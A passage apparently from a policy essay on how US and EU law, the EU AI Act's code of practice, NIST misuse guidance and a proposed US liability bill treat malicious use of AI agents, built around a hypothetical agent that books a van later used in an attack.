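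Federal law also requires online services to report sexual images of children they discover. This duty is easier to follow because the image is itself evidence of a crime, whereas a violent message may be fiction.

The European Union has a broader rule. Its Digital Services Act requires a company that hosts users' content to promptly tell the authorities if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The duty covers likely future crimes and doesn't depend on the technology involved, so it could apply to a planned crime that needs only a van. It is less clear when an AI agent counts as a hosting service.

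A national threshold like the one Eby proposed would relieve employees of setting policy during an emergency and prevent companies from competing to be the most discreet. But if the law punished companies for failing to report threats but never for reporting needlessly, they would report too much. American banks, which face penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions, already file millions of reports a year. A better law might require reports only when a trained reviewer finds a credible threat to life, and protect companies that make that judgment in good faith.

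### Rules written for AI

Current rules for AI developers concentrate on severe risks. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the EU's AI Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents, while the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models demands extensive measures against it. The code's safety chapter covers only the most advanced models. It singles out four dangers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
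- large-scale cyberattacks
- loss of human control over AI
- harmful manipulation of people.

Developers must look for other "systemic" risks, which the Act limits to those that come from the most advanced models' capabilities and can spread at scale. Mass fraud by agents might qualify, but a single van attack would not, because much older software can plan the route.

The AI Act also requires developers of these models to report serious incidents to regulators. These reports may help prevent similar incidents, but filing them is different from warning the police about a user before anyone gets hurt. The Act's separate duties for "high-risk" systems won't apply until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

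NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is a draft of voluntary guidelines from the US federal standards agency. It asks developers to identify how people might misuse a model, reduce the risk before release, and monitor and respond to misuse afterwards. Its examples include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or of adults who have not consented. The list is open-ended, but the draft applies to models that could pose a serious risk to public safety, and only to the risk a model adds to what existed before, so it largely leaves out route planning.

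The draft is more realistic about ordinary abilities than this scope suggests. It acknowledges that developers will struggle to predict how a general-purpose model will be misused, and that AI helps with only some of the many steps a harmful plan usually involves. It also notes that controls on physical materials may matter more than controls on the model. The guidelines don't create liability themselves, but in a negligence case a court could treat them as evidence of what a careful developer would do.

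The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, comes closest to a general liability rule. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The rule could cover ordinary capabilities because it isn't limited to a list of catastrophic risks. But "unintended" fits an agent that goes wrong better than one that does exactly what a malicious user wants. Even if the term covered anything the developer didn't intend, an agent that books a van has hardly acted against the people in the crowd its user later drives into.
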